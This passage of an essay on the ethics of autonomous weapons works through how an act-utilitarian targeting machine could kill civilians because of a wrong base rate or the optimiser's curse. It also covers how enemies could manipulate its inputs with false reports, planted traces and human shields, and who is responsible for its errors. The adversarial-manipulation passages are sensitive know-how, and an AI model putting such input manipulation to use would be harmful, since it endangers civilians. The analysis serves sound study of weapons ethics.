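Barnes would also let his officer set a principle aside in an extreme case, such as a nuclear bomb hidden in Denver, but he concedes that there is no easy way to teach her to recognise one. A weapon with this exception would go back to calculating consequences in the rarest cases, where it has the least data. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, rejects the exception, partly because he argues that sound strategy directs force at the enemy's military, so military necessity cannot require attacks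 on civilians. That is usually true, but a utilitarian can't assume it always is. A utilitarian could still leave the exception out of the weapon and let people decide in extreme cases.

### One wrong number

Brandt and Hare were largely concerned with human weaknesses, but a machine that is never frightened can go badly wrong because of a single input. Suppose the checkpoint weapon has a detector that flags 99% of cars with bombers and wrongly flags 1% of cars with families. To interpret a flag, the weapon also needs the *base rate*, the share of all cars that hold bombers. If it assumes one in ten, Bayes' rule gives

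$$P(\text{bomber} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92.$$

This is above the firing threshold of 0.77, so the weapon fires to kill. It shoots to disable every car without a flag.

If only one car in 1,000 holds a bomber, the correct figure is 9%. Out of 100,000 cars, 99,900 hold families, and the detector flags 999 of these. The weapon kills the 3,996 people inside. If it disabled every car instead, the bombers who got through would kill 120 soldiers.

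The table shows what happens at four true base rates if the weapon always assumes one in ten. It includes the soldiers who die when the detector misses a bomber but leaves out the bombers' own deaths, which are the same under both policies.

| True base rate | Flagged cars that hold bombers | Deaths per 100,000 cars: fire on flags | Deaths per 100,000 cars: always disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 3,997 | 120 |
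| 1 in 100 | 50% | 3,972 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 3,860 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 3,720 | 12,000 |

A machine is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 92 of every 100 cars it rates at 92% hold bombers. In the top row, only nine of every 100 such cars do. Testing the detector wouldn't reveal the problem, because it works as specified.

An army could quickly find out which rate is correct by having the weapon disable every car for a short trial and counting the flags. If one car in ten held a bomber, the detector would flag about 22 of the first 200 cars. At one in 1,000, it would flag about two. If the higher rate were correct, about 17 more people would die in a 200-car trial than if the weapon had fired on flagged cars from the start. At the lower rate, about eight fewer would die.

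The example mainly shows the need to check the inputs. A weapon with the correct base rate would have calculated a 9% chance that a flagged car held a bomber and disabled the car, as act utilitarianism requires. The simple rule, always disabling, is less safe when bombers are common. If one car in ten holds a bomber, the rule leads to more than three times as many deaths as firing on flagged cars. The two policies lead to the same number of deaths when about one car in 31 holds a bomber. An engineer who can't tell whether the rate is one in ten or one in 1,000 should choose the rule only if she thinks the higher rate has less than a 32% chance of being correct.

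She therefore needs the base rate to choose a rule, just as the weapon needs it to calculate. But she uses it once, when colleagues can challenge it and check it against records, while the weapon uses it for every car, possibly for months before anyone asks where it came from. A guard who shot a family on his first day would probably hesitate on his second, but the program would carry on until somebody changed the number. Every copy of the program would also make the same mistake, whereas guards would differ in theirs.

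### Why the best-looking act disappoints

A machine that picks the highest-scoring act tends to pick one it has overestimated, as happened with penalties for breaking rules. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper, and it occurs even if the estimates have no systematic bias. In their example, three options all have a true value of zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages about 1.5.

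The machine picks the act with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best act. Because the estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the truly best act equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the true value of the chosen act. So the average estimate for the chosen act can't be lower than its average true value, and it is usually higher.

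In war, this makes a machine too willing to attack. Suppose a drone can choose among ten possible strikes, each of which would in fact cause three more deaths than it prevents. The drone's forecasts are unbiased but have independent errors with a standard deviation of five lives. Each strike has a 27% chance of looking better than holding fire, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of the ten will. Giving the drone many poorly understood options can therefore cause needless deaths.

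Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what is typical for acts of that kind. With normally distributed values and errors, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $V$ is the forecast, $m$ is the average true value of such acts, $\sigma_\mu$ is how much the true values vary, and $\sigma_e$ is the typical size of the error. Suppose strikes of this kind cost three lives on average, with a standard deviation of two. If the drone forecasts that a strike will save ten lives, the corrected estimate is a loss of about one. The forecast would have to exceed 19 lives before the drone should fire.

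A corrected act-utilitarian machine would therefore behave much like one with a rule against such strikes, and would do so for utilitarian reasons. But the correction depends on knowing $m$ and both standard deviations, and an army that recorded dead civilians as combatants would get all three wrong. The curse is also milder when there are few options, as at the checkpoint.

### Enemies who know the formula

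These errors would occur even if nobody tried to cause them, but an enemy who learns the formula can also manipulate its inputs. In the bus-shelter case, the weapon fires to kill the bomber if one civilian is behind his car, and to disable the car if there are two. The enemy would therefore make sure that two people are always at the shelter. Using human shields is illegal, but it would give a bomber a one-in-five chance of getting through.

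The army could instead announce that the weapon will fire no matter how many people are in the shelter. This might save lives if it persuaded the enemy to stop using human shields. But some armed groups want the other side to kill civilians because the deaths help them recruit, and the announcement would make things worse against those groups. Fixed rules have similar weaknesses. Soldiers who know that a weapon never fires near cemeteries can gather in one. Gathering there can't make the weapon kill the wrong people, whereas false data can.

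Suppose one car in 100 actually carries a bomber, so half of all flagged cars hold families and the weapon disables flagged cars instead of firing on them. An insurgent who wants the army to shoot a family could spread false reports of bombers until the weapon's assumed rate reaches one in 20. The weapon would then calculate an 84% chance that a flagged car carries a bomber, and fire. The insurgent could also put traces of explosives on a family's car to make the detector flag it.

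A machine that always chooses the better of two outcomes is also easy to threaten. Suppose an enemy commander holds 50 prisoners and credibly promises to kill them unless the weapon lets through a truck bomb that will kill six soldiers. In that case alone, letting the truck through saves more lives. But once the threat has worked, the commander has reason to take 50 more prisoners. The calculation could include those later threats if someone predicted them, but a weapon that could not give in to threats would give him less reason to make them. Brandt made a related point about deterrence in his lecture. An army can deter an invasion with tactical nuclear weapons only if the enemy believes it will use them. A machine that reconsidered after the invasion began might calculate that using them would do more harm than good, and an enemy who expected this would be harder to deter.

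Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to exploit, but would also make it harder for the two sides to restrain each other. Enemy soldiers can't be sure that surrendering will save them if that depends on a secret calculation. Suppose two armies have weapons that decide this way, and each weapon estimates that destroying the enemy's field hospital would kill 30 people but save 40 by bringing its own side closer to victory, so both fire. The two sides can't both come closer to victory, so at least one estimate is wrong. If the effects cancel out, the attacks kill 60 people and save no one, and a rule against attacking hospitals would have prevented those deaths.

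Armies have reasoned this way before. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, declared that "sharp wars are brief" and therefore better for humanity. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, called a speedy end the greatest kindness in war. In France in 1870, Prussian troops burned villages and put prominent local people on trains to discourage attacks. They captured Napoleon III that September, but irregular fighters rose up across the country and the war lasted about four more months. Moltke blamed the new French government for prolonging it. His forecast wasn't absurd, since some harsh campaigns have ended quickly, but he could control how much force his army used without being able to control how long the French would resist.

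Restraint can also have military benefits. In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, Felter and Shapiro (2017) argue for what they call "courageous restraint". A weapon that calculates consequences could count those benefits if its programmers gave it good estimates, but the benefits are spread over months and depend on what local people come to expect of the army. People can learn a consistent rule more easily than a threshold that changes with the latest intelligence.

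### Who answers for the weights?

If the weapon kills 3,996 people because someone entered one in ten instead of one in 1,000, people will want to know who is responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon there may be no satisfactory answer:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
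2. The programmers can't be, if the machine makes choices they could neither predict nor control, especially if they warned the army about this.
3. The commander can't be, if his orders did not determine whom the machine attacked.
4. The machine can't be, because nobody could punish it in any meaningful sense.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command. Civilian leaders and senior officers decide which weapons to use and under what limits, so they can share the blame for what follows. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compared weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard of reliability. If it falls because they missed the standard, they are responsible. If the standard was too low, the people who set it are responsible. If a bridge that meets an adequate standard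 fails in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that doesn't make it wrong to build bridges.

Sparrow's argument is weakest against a weapon that uses an explicit formula. Someone chose to count each death equally, someone estimated that disabling shots fail one time in five, and someone supplied the base rate. An investigator could trace each number to a person and ask what evidence they had. The analyst who guessed one in ten may be less to blame than the officer who saw 11 flags per 1,000 cars instead of the expected 108 and didn't ask why. But if 30 people each supply one reasonable-looking number and nobody checks how the numbers work together, each may still bear little responsibility. Arkin's governor requires someone to accept responsibility for a mission, but that person may never have seen the table of limits.

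Act utilitarians would approach the first step of Sparrow's argument differently, because they judge blaming someone, like any other act, by its consequences. They don't need to find a person who deserves to suffer for the deaths, but they do need people who expect to answer for mistakes, because such people check their figures. A weapon that killed slightly fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but left nobody with a reason to improve it, might lead to more deaths in the long run. An army could reduce this risk by recording who approved each figure, what evidence they used and when they must review it.

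That record is harder to keep when a machine has learned its weights from examples. If the machine values one nationality's lives above another's, nobody decided that it should, so there is no decision for anyone to sign. The army can still hold someone responsible for choosing the training data, testing how the model weighs lives against each other, and deploying it without that test.
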